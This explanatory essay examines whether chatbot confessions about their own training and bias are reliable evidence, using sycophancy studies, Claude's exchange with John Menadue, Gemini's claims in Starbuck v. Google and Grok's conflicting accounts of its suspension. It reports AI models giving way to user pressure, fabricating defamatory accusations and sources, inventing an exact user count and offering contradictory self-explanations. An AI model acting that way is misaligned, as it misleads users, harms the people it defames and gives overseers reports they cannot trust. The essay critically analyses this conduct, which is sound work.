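They did find other sources of pressure. Developers increasingly use AI judges to score replies during training. Judges told to value qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony raised a small Llama model's rate of inappropriate agreement about 3 points above the rate with judges told to play those qualities down. Placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised the rate by 7 points on average across 14 models. A chatbot with a memory feature may well have such a profile available when its user starts to argue.

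Removing flattering examples from the training data may not solve the problem either. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), a model became more sycophantic after training on preferred and rejected replies that two other models had written, even though the preferred replies agreed with the user slightly less often than the rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%). When only one reply in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was the preferred reply 10.6% of the time. The researchers think the signal was spread thinly over many examples, none of which looked sycophantic. If so, a company could inspect its data, find nothing wrong and still end up with a chatbot that gives in too easily.

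### The user's doubt as information

Some reversals may be a reasonable response to evidence more than an attempt to please the user. In ordinary conversation, people object to wrong answers more often than to right ones, so an objection is some evidence of a mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that users are three times as likely to object to a wrong answer as to a right one. A model that was 60% confident in its answer should then drop to 33% after an objection and look for a better one, while a model that was 90% confident should drop only to 75% and keep its answer. In most of these experiments, the user objects whether or not the answer is right, so a model that reasonably treats an objection as evidence of a mistake will sometimes give up a right answer.

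*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) offers some support for this account. The researchers had Qwen3-8B produce ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions and measured its confidence in each candidate separately. If the candidates exclude one another, the confidences should add up to no more than 1. They often added up to more, and the average total was higher on questions the model got wrong. The less the model seems to know about a subject, the more readily it accepts whatever claim it is given. The researchers point out that this may not be strictly irrational, since a claim might be somewhat more credible because someone has put it in the prompt.

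Doubt can't explain every reversal, though. In Lee's tests with long replies, Qwen3-4B abandoned 11% of the correct answers to which it had assigned a probability of at least 90%. An objection without reasons would justify that only if users were at least nine times as likely to object to wrong answers as to right ones, or if the model's confidence was too high.

The more charitable explanation does little to help someone who wants to cite a concession. If the model changed its answer because the user doubted it, the concession only repeats the user's doubt, and counting it as a second opinion counts the same evidence twice.

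### Polite agreement and a changed position

A model can tell a user "You're absolutely right" and still keep its original claim. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) collected 32,340 replies from 14 models to users who disputed an answer on one of seven subjects, including health, law and history. They recorded separately whether each reply was accommodating and whether it kept the original claim. About 85% of the replies validated the user in some way, while 65% kept the claim.

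Apologies were also a poor guide to whether a claim had changed. A third of the replies contained an apology, and 59% of those left the claim unchanged, compared with 68% of replies without one. Apologies appeared in 22.5% of replies to mild challenges and 42.4% of replies to strong ones.

The share of replies that dropped the claim entirely ranged from 0.8% for GPT-5.2 to 40% for a small DeepSeek model. An automated judge classified the replies. It often disagreed with a human about whether a claim had been kept intact or softened, and human annotators disagreed with each other nearly as often. Judgments about whether a claim had been kept or dropped were more reliable.

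Lee found an extreme case in OLMo-2 7B. With long replies, it opened 80% of its responses with a concession but gave up only 20% of its correct answers, so the opening line alone would usually mislead a reader. On a factual question, readers can check the model's final answer. This is harder when the claim is about the model itself, because a reply such as "You're right, I was biased" may contain nothing beyond the polite concession, leaving no second answer to compare with the first.

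People also miss disagreement that a model has expressed. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) gave seven models requests in five languages for study resources or academic papers, each containing a false statement. The models objected to the statement in 65% of their replies, but 29% of all replies mixed objection with praise or confirmation, which usually came first.

The researchers then showed real replies to 300 English, German and Chinese speakers, who rated the accuracy of each false statement before and after reading the reply. English speakers rated the statement as inaccurate afterwards 29% of the time when the reply objected only indirectly, and 47% of the time when it refuted the statement explicitly. The Chinese speakers showed a different pattern, and none of the participants was arguing with a chatbot about its own bias. But if readers overlook a correction inside a friendly reply,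 someone looking for an admission may well mistake the friendliness for agreement.

### From trivia to a model's own training

Nearly all of these rates come from questions with answers that someone can grade. The model's training data usually includes relevant facts, so the model can compare a user's objection with them, and Lee's results suggest that it uses those facts better when it has room to. Questions about the model's own training are different, because the model has no log of that training to check.

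Wang and Stengel-Eskin found that models were most suggestible where they knew least, which suggests that models would give way more easily on questions about themselves. But the experiments used trivia and biographies, and training could have the opposite effect. Developers teach models set answers about themselves, and a model might stick to a well-rehearsed denial under pressure that would make it change a trivia answer.

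None of these experiments tests whether the results carry over to a model's statements about itself. The nearest evidence is a category in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' data that covers disputed claims about the nature of AI. In two of the collections, people preferred the more agreeable reply to such claims by 11 and 12 points, and in the third they preferred the less agreeable one by 3 points. Those figures measure which replies people like, not how often a model abandons a true statement about itself when someone objects.

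The researchers also put users' claims about AI to the models, but each model gave a single reply and had no earlier answer to defend. To find out whether a model gives way as often about its own training as about trivia, researchers would have to press it with the same objections on trivia and on facts about its training that they already knew. They would also have to accuse it of training it never had.

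## Claude's account of its bias on Israel and Palestine, November 2026

Claude's concessions to Bernie Sanders were mostly about politics. In November 2026 John Menadue got a longer one about Claude's own training, a subject on which the pushback experiments are little help. Menadue, a former Australian diplomat who founded the policy journal *Pearls and Irritations*, had asked Claude to summarise a report on media coverage of Gaza by Francesca Albanese, the United Nations special rapporteur on the occupied Palestinian territories. According to the journalist Jonathan Cook (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI confesses it’s been trained to protect Israel*, Claude instead attacked Albanese and then, when questioned, said it had a "structural" bias from its Western training text.

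The US government has imposed financial sanctions on Albanese, and in February 2026 ministers and officials in France and Czechia called for her to resign. Amnesty International (2026) replied that ministers in five European countries had attacked her on the basis of a misleadingly cut video. Whether her critics are right does not affect the value of Claude's explanation as evidence about Claude.

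### The request, the answer and the questions

Cook quotes about 280 words of Claude's explanation, with at least two cuts. He describes the first answer as "a character assassination" without quoting it, and does not give the wording of Menadue's questions. He links to an article Menadue published that month, *AI and the dangers of bias dressed up as balance*, which is a better starting point for judging the first answer than Cook's description.

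The wording of Menadue's questions matters because they may have contained the explanation. Claude had to come up with a cause itself if he only asked why he hadn't got a summary. But if he asked whether it was repeating the Western media's line on Albanese, it only had to agree, as Tran's small model often did when a user supplied the answer.

Claude apparently had some information about Menadue when it explained itself to him. In the quoted passages, it told him that he could catch its bias on subjects he knew well, "as you do on Palestine, on Australian politics, on health policy". A request to summarise a UN report gives no hint that the user knows about health policy. Claude could have got this from earlier messages, from a memory feature or from Menadue's name, since he is a public figure.

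Menadue's opinions were already public. The blurb for his article *Our media refuse to call out genocide in Gaza*, which appears under *Humanitarian propaganda conceals the real famine in Gaza* in his journal, Pearls and Irritations, accuses "our legacy media" of having enabled genocide through its attachment to Israel. In the journal's *"Fairness and balance" in reporting genocide?*, a contributor had attacked a critic who used the slogan "Fair and Balanced" against its Gaza coverage. Claude's explanation combined the same two complaints, that Western media framing had shaped its answers and that its "balance" was really bias.

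Albanese's report was another possible source, since it is also about slanted coverage. Claude itself compared Anthropic to "the media institutions Albanese's report analyses".

The explanation could still be true. Menadue and Albanese could be right about the media, and Claude could be right to apply their criticism to itself. But a model with no access to the causes of its answer could have written the same passage by applying the user's views, or those in the report, to itself.

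### "Trained on" and "trained to"

The claims grow between the first answer and the headline, though not in every respect.

| | First answer, as Cook describes it | Claude's explanation | Cook's headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | Criticism of Albanese in place of a summary | Too much deference to US and Israeli positions, in the name of balance | Protection of Israel |
| Scope | One reply | Contested political questions, particularly on Israel and Palestine | Israel |
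| Cause | None | Mostly Western, English-language training text | Training |
| Aim | None | None, apart from a "pressure" not to take sides against powerful states | To protect Israel |

The first answer is direct evidence of behaviour, but it is only one reply about one report. It can't establish Claude's claim that the answer reflected a lasting tendency, "not a one-off error", or that this tendency extended to questions about China, Russia and any country the US government treats as an ally or adversary.

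The explanation also describes a somewhat different fault from the one Menadue complained about. As Cook tells it, Menadue asked for a summary and got an attack on the author. Claude confessed mainly to false balance, such as treating findings of the International Court of Justice and Israeli denials as equivalent. A model with that fault could still summarise the report and then add the other side's objections, so false balance doesn't explain the missing summary. People on either side of the conflict could recognise that omission as a failure to do what the user asked.

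Claude said it was trained *on* Western media and US government framing, which is different from being trained *to* protect Israel, as the headline puts it. A child who grows up in Texas may pick up a Texan accent without anyone training her to speak that way. The headline implies that someone meant Claude to protect Israel, and the word "confesses" suggests that Claude had been hiding this.

The closest thing to evidence of an aim is at the end of the quoted passage, where Claude mentions "the pressure not to be seen as 'taking sides' against powerful states". Claude doesn't say who applied this pressure or at what stage of training. Not taking sides is also different from protecting one side, although critics of false balance would reply that it often has the same effect.

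Cook could defend the headline with his wider theory that chatbots are an extension of the corporate media, whose purpose is to "manufacture consent" for the enrichment of the very rich. The phrase echoes Edward Herman and Noam Chomsky's 1988 book *Manufacturing Consent*, which explained slanted news by ownership, advertising and reliance on official sources, without requiring anyone to give orders. On that view, an institution can serve a purpose that nobody in it wrote down. This may be a reasonable way to think about institutions, but the purpose then comes from Cook's theory, while the headline attributes it to Claude's confession.

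Someone who reads only the headline can't see the difference. Cook's *Listen* (2026), the page for the audio version, repeats the headline above a player and a short subtitle, and its text includes none of Claude's words.

### Different kinds of claim in one admission

Some of what Claude admitted was already public knowledge, and Claude could repeat it without knowing anything about its own case. Developers train large language models mostly on English text, and critics have complained for years about whose views that text contains. The London Review of Books' *Stochastic Parrots* described a paper in which the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and her co-writers argued that much of the text behind GPT-3 came from forums that under-represent women and older people. In Australia, a contributor to the Centre for Media Transition's *Ethics and responsibility* (2024) worried that AI companies' deals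 with "predominantly western mainstream media" would recycle old stereotypes.

But not all English text favours Western governments. *Pearls and Irritations* and Cook both publish in English. Claude also criticised itself in English, probably drawing on the same training text as its first answer. So language can't by itself explain why Claude's two answers leaned in opposite directions. A fuller explanation would have to show why Claude drew on one strand of English-language writing by default and on the other only under questioning. The first strand might be more common in the training data, or later training might have favoured it, or the second answer might have come more from Menadue than from anything in Claude.

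Claude's claim that Western framing caused its first answer to attack Albanese is much harder to support, because other explanations fit what Cook describes. Albanese's report came out in July 2026, possibly after the training text for Menadue's version of Claude ended. If Menadue named the report without attaching it, Claude may have had no report to summarise but plenty of text about the controversy around Albanese. Attaching the report would fix that problem, but it wouldn't correct a slant in the training text.

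Claude may also have searched the web and found mostly news stories about Albanese. Ynetnews' *Claude increasingly trips over Russian, Iranian propaganda, report says* offers a similar explanation for a different failure. Even negative attention can push propaganda sites up the search rankings, so AI systems keep finding them.

Novara Media's *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF* describes articles published in the hope of influencing chatbots' answers, as part of a $100,000 campaign by an advertising agency working for the Israeli state. The agency found in its own tests that ChatGPT and other models were drawing on the articles. When Novara Media ran similar tests on ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity, none used them as a source, so the campaign is a weak explanation for Claude's answer to Menadue.

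Researchers with much more evidence have struggled to identify causes. *AI models may be stifling political speech, a study warns* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Oversight Board, which Meta funds, had found leading models twice as likely to refuse to criticise repressive governments. The board could not determine why (Fortune, 2026). It suggested that the models might have absorbed biases from their training data, or that companies might have weighed their risks and liabilities. Claude settled on the first kind of explanation after some questions from one user. It could know the cause better than the board did only if it could observe what had produced its answer.

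Fortune also describes a study that gives the general idea some independent support. Scholars at American universities questioned chatbots in different languages and found that US-built models were vulnerable to foreign governments' influence when trained on non-English text that those governments had shaped. If slanted text in one language can affect a model's answers, slanted text in English presumably can too. That makes Claude's explanation more plausible, but the study would support it just as much if Claude had never given it.

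Claude told Menadue to be cautious about its first response on any question involving US allies or adversaries. Outside tests can check a claim this broad, and the results so far are mixed. Euronews' *AI more critical of Western leaders than autocrats, study finds* (2026) appeared the day before Constantin's article and probably covers the same study. A model that had simply absorbed the US government's worldview would presumably be harsher on America's adversaries than on Western leaders. But a model could be lenient towards autocrats and also favour Israel, so the finding complicates Claude's account without refuting it.

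A model could also use such findings to admit to the opposite bias. If a user thought Claude was too soft on Iran and pressed it about the propaganda report, Claude might explain just as fluently that hostile governments had flooded its sources.

When Claude said of its own approach, "That is not neutrality," it assumed that a neutral answer gives a court's findings more weight than a government's denials. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes a different standard, under which as many people as possible on each side should say that an answer fairly includes their perspective, and the same percentage of each side should approve of it. To apply this standard to Claude's first answer, someone would have to show the answer to people on both sides. Claude's later explanation might also fail, since it refers to events in Gaza as genocide, a charge that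 Israel rejects. Other people will think that legal findings should count for more than approval, and Claude couldn't determine which standard is right through introspection, however good.

Cook reports that Claude also admitted Menadue would get the same response in a new conversation. Anyone with the original request can check this by sending it in new chats with memory switched off. A few attempts may not be enough, because a model's answers vary. If Claude attacked Albanese in 30% of new chats, there would still be about a 17% chance of seeing no attack in five chats.

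If the attack kept coming back, that would be good evidence of a real tendency, independent of Claude's own account. It would not show that Claude had identified the cause correctly, because a missing report or unhelpful search results could produce the same answer every time, just as a slant in the training text could. If the attack rarely came back, Claude's statement that it was "not a one-off error" would look doubtful, at least for this request.

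### Whether Cook can rely on the admission

Cook wrote partly to correct people who had been impressed by the exchange, some of whom had praised Claude's ability to "self-reflect" and compared it favourably with corporate journalists. He calls this thinking dangerous because, in his view, Claude has no self and cannot reflect. He also rejects the hope that it had learned from its mistake, since the next conversation starts from nothing. His subtitle calls the appearance of honesty an illusion that makes chatbots "gaslight us more persuasively".

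In the same passage, though, he says that Claude's data is heavily skewed towards Western establishment sources, "as it admits above". To explain why Claude doesn't learn, he quotes Grok saying that it can't refer to other conversations. Grok wrote this after a long argument with a user, and included the phrase "which you rightly argue". If these models can't reflect on themselves, it is hard to see why their admissions should support claims about how they work.

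Cook's best defence is that he doesn't need the chatbots' admissions as evidence. A parrot can repeat a true sentence, and there is evidence apart from Claude's statements that training text leans towards English-language sources. He could be using "admits" loosely, to mean that the output matches what he already has reason to believe. He also doesn't need Grok's word that chatbots usually start each conversation afresh. On this reading his position is consistent, but the quotations are only illustrations, and removing them would leave his case just as strong. The headline would have to go too, because it presents the confession as the news.

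A harder problem for his theory is that he counts both of Claude's answers as evidence for it. He says the first protected the establishment and the second, which criticised the establishment at length, was a more persuasive form of deception. A theory that fits both answers gets little support from either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model deliberately trained to protect Israel would, under this questioning, make an admission like Claude's in 20% of conversations, because its developers would have tried to prevent it, and that a model which had merely picked up a slant from its sources would do so in 60%. The likelihood ratio for deliberate training would be one third, so the admission would lower an initial 50% probability of deliberate training to 25%.

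Cook could answer that developers who wanted Claude to protect Israel would have little reason to prevent the admission, because it came late in one conversation with an unusually well-informed user. Anyone who asked for a summary and left would see only the first answer. If so, the two percentages might be about equal, and the admission would be no evidence either way about whether anyone trained Claude to do this.

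## Gemini's admission in Starbuck v. Google

In his headline, Jonathan Cook turned Claude's remarks about its sources into a claim about its developers' aims. In Starbuck v. Google, Gemini itself made such a claim about its own developers.

Robby Starbuck is an American filmmaker and activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes. On 22 October 2025 he sued Google for defamation in a Delaware state court. The complaint, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Russell, Baughman and colleagues, 2025), lists 22 false statements that Google's AI made about him between 14 August and 17 October 2025. The AI wrote, among other things, that several women had accused him of sexual assault, that he took part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and that he pleaded guilty after shooting a man in the leg. It cited nonexistent news articles as support. Google has not argued that any of the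 statements are true.

Proving them false is not enough for Starbuck to win. Both sides have so far treated him as a public figure, and under US law a public figure must also prove "actual malice". This means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, and it has little to do with spite. When the defendant is a company, the plaintiff must show that the people responsible for the publication had this state of mind. Starbuck therefore needs evidence of what people at Google knew, and his lawyers offer Gemini's statements as part of that evidence.

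### What the chatbots admitted

The earliest admission is in paragraph 35 of the complaint. In December 2023 Starbuck asked Bard, Gemini's predecessor, whether it had ever lied about him. Bard answered that it had been doing so since October and that Google had "acknowledged the error and apologized to Starbuck". His lawyers write that Google had done neither. Bard's falsehoods are only background to the suit, although Claims Journal reported the case as one about Bard. The 22 statements at issue all date from 2025, after Google had merged Bard into Gemini.

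In August 2025 someone pressed another Google chatbot, Gemma, about the abuse allegations it had described. Gemma admitted that it had fabricated them, but then said that the women, whom it had also invented, had really complained about "workplace mistreatment".

The admissions that matter most to the suit are in paragraphs 77 to 80, which begin with Gemini's answers on 9 September 2025. Gemini said it had a "specific and dangerous tendency to fabricate information when prompted about Robby Starbuck". It called this a "deliberate, engineered bias" rather than a mere bug, and said it was meant to harm people with whom Google's executives disagreed politically. It said it had given false information about Starbuck to "approximately 2,843,917 unique users" and that its own attempts to flag the problem with Google had "been met with inaction". Later it said Google's motive was to silence a critic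 of its censorship policies and discourage others. It said it was disclosing this in the hope that those responsible would be held accountable.

The 22 statements are good evidence that Google's models fabricated things about Starbuck, with or without an admission. They don't show that anyone intended this. They also don't show that it was specific to him, because the models may have invented crimes for many other people.

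Starbuck's lawyers offer one comparison that doesn't depend on an admission. Bard wrote arguments for executing Starbuck, but it refused to argue that "AOC should be put to death for offending people". (AOC is Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who announced the data-centre bill with Bernie Sanders.) This difference could reveal a political bias, but it comes from a single pair of requests, and Bard had already made up a claim that Starbuck admired a notorious white supremacist and based its arguments on that. A fairer test would repeat identical requests about both people many times. Even then, a difference wouldn't show that anyone at Google had wanted it.

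Bard and Gemini also disagreed about Google's response, with Bard saying that Google had apologised and Gemini saying that the company was refusing to act. Starbuck's lawyers reject Bard's account and rely on Gemini's. This is reasonable, because Starbuck would know if he had received an apology, and he says that his own warnings to Google achieved nothing. But that means the support for Gemini's account comes from his experience, and Gemini's statement adds little to it.

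Gemini also said it had raised the alarm itself, but the complaint describes no channel for doing so. Starbuck had publicly accused Google on X in December 2023 and again in February 2024. Gemini could have taken the story of ignored warnings from text about him or from the user's messages.

### A count with seven digits

Investigators put more trust in a confession that contains a detail only the culprit could know, and Gemini's figure of 2,843,917 people looks like that kind of detail. For Gemini to have the real count, Google would have had to record its AI's answers about Starbuck, identify the false ones, count the different people who received them and give the chatbot the total. Chatbots don't ordinarily have access to other users' conversations.

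The complaint itself gives reasons to doubt the figure. It oddly puts "approximately" before seven exact digits, although software can produce an estimate without rounding it. The dates are a bigger problem. In paragraph 79, Gemini gives the figure on 9 September, but paragraph 11 gives the same figure as of 22 October, the day of filing. According to the complaint, Google's AI kept defaming Starbuck during those six weeks, so a real running total should have risen. But the lawyers may have repeated the last figure they had.

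It is also unclear what the figure covers. The first dated falsehood that the lawyers attribute to Gemini by name is from 26 August, two weeks before the count, and most of the earlier ones on their list came from Gemma. They cite Google's chief executive as saying that the Gemini app had more than 400 million monthly users in 2025. For the figure to be right, about one in 140 of those users would have had to ask about Starbuck and receive a falsehood. That seems high for one activist, though the count might cover two years and several products.

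The falsehoods in this case also typically include exact details. Google's AI invented a shooting with a date (16 February 2002), a place (a parking lot in Nashville), a victim (Michael Farris) and a weapon (a 9mm handgun). On the same day that Gemini gave the user count, it invented four women who had accused Starbuck of sexual misconduct, with a first name for each and the publication that had supposedly reported her story.

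If a model supplies exact details this readily when it has no information, the details are not evidence that it has any. People who invent a figure often choose a round one because an exact one is easier to disprove, but a language model can produce seven digits as easily as one. An exact figure that the model had no apparent way of learning is therefore a reason to trust the statements around it less.

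In September 2025 anyone with the original prompts could have asked for the count again in several new chats. A figure from a log would have stayed the same or risen slightly, while an invented one would probably have changed each time. The test is harder to run now because the number has appeared in the complaint, the judge's opinion and at least one article about the case, and a model that repeats it may be drawing on one of those texts.

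### Google's objection

Google asked the court to dismiss the suit in November 2025. It argued that Starbuck had purposely misused its tools to make them "hallucinate", or produce fluent falsehoods, and that he hadn't named anyone who was actually misled (Brittain, 2025, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*). On the day he sued, a Google spokesperson had said that a creative enough user can get a chatbot to say something misleading (PPC Land, 2025, *Activist sues Google over AI generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*). Starbuck's lawyer called Google's argument "equal parts rank falsehood and victim blaming".

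Google also objected to the use of the admissions. As Judge Meghan Adams summarises the objection in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), Starbuck spends most of his complaint arguing that Google's AI routinely misrepresents the truth about him, then asks the court to believe the AI's figure for how many people it misinformed.

Those two requests don't contradict each other, because a model that invents news stories could in principle be accurate about its own design. Gemma was right when it said that it had fabricated the abuse allegations. We know this because Starbuck says nobody had accused him and because the articles Gemma cited don't exist. Starbuck needs similar evidence from outside the model to support what Gemini says about Google.

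Such a check would involve asking Gemini similar questions whose answers Google knows but hasn't published, such as how many people asked about some other activist last month, whether the developers deliberately built in a particular habit, or what the company did about another user's complaint. If Gemini answered these correctly, its statements about Starbuck would deserve some weight. The closest thing in the complaint to such a test is Bard's claim about the apology, which Starbuck could check and says was false. One mistake by an older chatbot is weak evidence about Gemini, but the complaint contains no example of a similar claim that proved correct.

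Gemini's first admission also weakens the others. If Gemini tends to fabricate when prompted about Starbuck, its statements about the engineered bias, the number of users and the motive are suspect too, because they were also answers to prompts about Starbuck. Those statements could still be true, but Starbuck's lawyers can't rely on the first admission without accepting that it casts doubt on the rest.

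Google's claim that manipulative prompts produced the admissions is hard to assess, because the complaint rarely quotes the prompts. Some were clearly loaded. When someone asked how many victims Starbuck had, Gemma said that at least eight women had come forward. The complaint doesn't quote the prompts behind Gemini's statements of 9 September. It says that Gemini "confirmed" the bias, which could mean that the user had suggested it first. The statement is a self-report either way, but readers would need to see the prompts to tell whether it is also a concession.

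Mind Matters' *Does It Matter WHY a Chatbot Slanders You?* (2025) lists what Google wanted to know, including which service gave the answers, whether the questions were leading, whether the user was genuinely looking for information, and "who was at the keyboard". Its writer, a lawyer, considers these questions a distraction from the harm the falsehoods can do. He has a point about the falsehoods, because if ordinary users asked who Starbuck was and read that he was a rapist, it hardly matters how anyone phrased the tests. But the admission is useful only as evidence, and its value depends on the answers to Google's questions.

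### The ruling of July 2026

On 24 July 2026 Adams denied Google's motion to dismiss in full. A court decides such a motion before either side has to produce evidence. It assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, draws reasonable inferences in his favour and asks whether he could win. Delaware requires only that winning be possible, while federal courts require somewhat more. Volokh and Bambauer discussed the ruling six days later in *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), and the summary of their conversation calls Delaware's pleading rules "unusually permissive".

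By that standard, Adams would not rule out that Google's AI "can review and understand its own programming and design", that it therefore knows its makers engineered it to defame people like Starbuck, and that it reported this accurately. She also thought it possible that the AI tracks its users, that its user count was correct, and that Starbuck had not improperly manipulated it. Google wanted her to infer that manipulative prompts had produced the admissions, but at this stage she could not draw inferences in Google's favour.

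Adams did not find that any of this was true, including Gemini's confession. She wrote that the court "intends to convey no agreement with the truth" of the complaint, and she acknowledged that the theory about Gemini's self-knowledge was "sensational".

A theory with several steps can be possible and still very unlikely. Suppose, generously, that each of the three steps about Gemini's programming had a 50% chance of being true if the steps before it were. The chance that all three were true would then be one in eight. The theory would still count as possible, as it presumably would if the chance were one in a thousand.

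Gemini's admission is especially doubtful where it moves from how Gemini was programmed to why. Even if Gemini could inspect every number in its own network, it would find at most a tendency to disparage Starbuck. To establish that the tendency was deliberate, it would also need a record of what its developers intended, such as a system prompt. If Google had instructed Gemini to discredit its executives' opponents, Gemini could have repeated the instruction accurately without any introspection. But Starbuck's lawyers don't say that Gemini quoted such an instruction.

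The admissions affected the ruling. Adams wrote that the user count provided the "necessary link" between the statements on Starbuck's list and readers other than Starbuck. The admission of engineered bias was one of several allegations bearing on actual malice. Starbuck had also warned Google on X, and his lawyers had sent its legal department letters on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements. Two strangers had asked him about accusations that they or people they knew had found through Google's AI. The suit might well have survived without the admissions, though perhaps over fewer statements.

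When Starbuck sued, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh called the admissions "red herrings." In court, an admission is usually a statement by one party, or by someone who speaks for it, that the other side can use against it. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025), Volokh doubted that an AI's statements count as its maker's admissions, or even as evidence of the facts or the law. That reasoning would also exclude Gemma's opinion that Starbuck could sue Google, which his lawyers quote twice. Volokh saw more promise in the allegation that Google's executives and lawyers knew about the falsehoods and let them continue, because actual malice depends on the company's knowledge rather than the AI's.

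Volokh's point also undermines another of the complaint's arguments for malice, that Google's chatbots admitted to fabrications and then kept fabricating. A chatbot's admission in one conversation doesn't normally carry over to the next, and people at Google may never have seen it, so the later fabrications don't show bad faith the way they would in a person.

The ruling may encourage other people to question a chatbot before suing its maker. An admission is easy to obtain, and in Delaware one has now helped a plaintiff get access to a company's internal records. In the ruling's defence, Starbuck had no other way to see those records, and a judge who dismissed Gemini's statement without evidence would also have been guessing about what Gemini can do. The theory was still attracting attention in September 2026, when Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, asked what happens when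 a chatbot "allegedly rats out its maker". That month, Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) reported that a federal court had let another person's suit go forward.

### What discovery could settle

The next stage is discovery, in which each side can demand documents and testimony from the other. There should be better evidence on everything Gemini said in paragraphs 77 to 80 than its own statements.

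| Gemini's claim | Where to look | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| It fabricates about Starbuck in particular | Logs, and repeated tests with other names | A higher rate of falsehoods about him than about similar activists |
| The bias is deliberate | System prompts, training instructions, design documents | A plan or instruction aimed at Starbuck or people like him |
| It misinformed 2,843,917 users | Logs of answers about Starbuck | A matching count, and a way for Gemini to have seen it |
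| It flagged the problem to Google | Records of any reporting channel open to Gemini | A report from before 9 September 2025 |
| Google wanted to silence a critic | Emails and testimony from the people responsible | Evidence that they discussed this aim |

Anyone assessing the admission should first read the full conversation of 9 September to see who first mentioned a deliberate bias, whether Gemini initially denied it and how hard the user pressed. Google's engineers could then replay the conversation with a control accusation, one known to be false, and press it just as hard. They could replace Starbuck with someone the executives have no quarrel with and change nothing else. If Gemini again confessed to an engineered bias, its confession about Starbuck would be worth very little. Google would need to have kept the version of Gemini that was running that day, because a newer one might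 answer differently.

The logs could also show that Gemini was wrong without defeating Starbuck's claim. If only 4,000 people had received the falsehoods, Gemini's figure would be far too high, but Starbuck could still base his claim on those 4,000 readers. A true count close to 2,843,917 would strongly support Gemini, since a lucky guess would be so unlikely. Google would then have to explain how the chatbot got the number.

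A search of the design documents may be less conclusive. An instruction to discredit Starbuck would prove the central charge and make Gemini's admission irrelevant. If a thorough search found nothing, that would be strong evidence against a deliberate plan, though critics could still say that nobody wrote the plan down. It would not rule out an unintended slant.

Google relied on an earlier case, Walters v. OpenAI, in which a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, but that ruling came after discovery. By then, as Adams explains, OpenAI had evidence of the accuracy warnings that ChatGPT's users saw, and the plaintiff had no evidence that anyone at the company could have known the output would probably be false. Adams had no such evidence before her, and she left open what the admission is worth until discovery shows how someone obtained it. To win, Starbuck will have to prove actual malice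 by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard than showing that it is possible.

The two letters to Google's legal department may matter more than anything Gemini said. Neither side gave the court a copy, so Adams didn't know which falsehoods the letters identified. If the letters described the same accusations that Google's AI later repeated, and if they reached people who could have stopped it, Starbuck could show what Google knew without quoting a chatbot.

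## Grok's explanations and apologies in the news

Starbuck's lawyers can now ask Google for records to compare with Gemini's statements. Reporters can't demand records that way, and twice within five months they had little to go on except what xAI's chatbot Grok had posted about itself. Grok has an account on X, the social network Elon Musk owns along with xAI, and replies publicly when users tag it.

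### The suspension of August 2025

X briefly suspended Grok's account on 11 August 2025, and users asked Grok what had happened. In one answer, quoted in NDTV's *Elon Musk's Grok Account Briefly Suspended On X?*, Grok said it "was never suspended" and that the screenshot showing otherwise was fake. BOOM's *Grok pulled offline then reappears* reports that Grok gave different reasons in French and Portuguese posts. The Hill's *Grok account briefly suspended on X* (2025) and an AFP story published by Such TV as *Grok chatbot sparks confusion over suspension following Gaza discussion* each give another version.

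| What Grok said about the suspension | Request, where known | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| It never happened | Unknown | NDTV |
| X's rules on "hateful conduct", after answers that people saw as antisemitic | Unknown (in English) | NDTV |
| Grok had said that Israel and the US are committing genocide in Gaza | Unknown | NDTV |
| Grok had quoted FBI figures on homicide by race, and users mass-reported it | Unknown (in French) | BOOM |
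| "Bugs or mass reports" | Unknown (in Portuguese) | BOOM |
| The reason "remains unclear" | Why its account was removed | The Hill |
| A July update loosened its filters, and its blunt answers on Gaza triggered hate-speech flags | Questions from an AFP reporter | Such TV |

Some of these answers are compatible. X might have flagged the posts about genocide as hateful conduct, as one reply reproduced by NDTV says, and complaints about the homicide figures could have arrived on the same day. But X can't have both suspended the account and never suspended it, and if a bug was the whole cause, no post led to the suspension. At most one of several incompatible explanations can be true, so the fact that Grok gave an explanation is a poor reason to prefer it to the others.

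Grok's contradictions also limit how reliable its explanations could have been. If it had given three incompatible reasons in 50%, 30% and 20% of its replies, at most half of the replies could have been right, and only if the most common reason was true. Nobody counted the actual replies, so we don't know the actual limit. Consistent answers would not have been strong evidence of accuracy either, since Tran's small model repeated its trivia errors in new chats.

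Musk replied to one of the Gaza answers that the suspension "was just a dumb error" and that Grok "doesn't actually know why it was suspended". When The Daily Beast sought comment for *X Suspends Its Own Chatbot After Grok Spews Hate Speech Again*, xAI pointed to that reply, so it is the closest thing to a company explanation. The reply explains little, because the suspension would also have been an error if X's software had wrongly acted on complaints about Grok's Gaza posts. Musk also had an interest in denying that X had punished Grok for criticising Israel.

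His remark that Grok didn't know the reason is easier to believe, because the contradictions support it. Someone at X, or X's software, suspended the account, which would have left no trace in Grok's network. Grok couldn't have found the reason even through perfect introspection, so it would have had to read it somewhere.

Some of what Grok read may have been its own posts. The answer in The Hill began sensibly by saying that the reason was unclear because neither company had made an official statement, but it then cited what "Grok itself claimed in now-deleted posts" about Gaza. NDTV noted that Grok repeated the Gaza explanation in several posts, which could look like corroboration to a reader. If the later replies drew on the earlier ones, the repetition adds no evidence. The denial also seems to have reused old material. It blamed the fake screenshot on a "July 2025 glitch", and xAI had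 publicly explained a real incident from that July.

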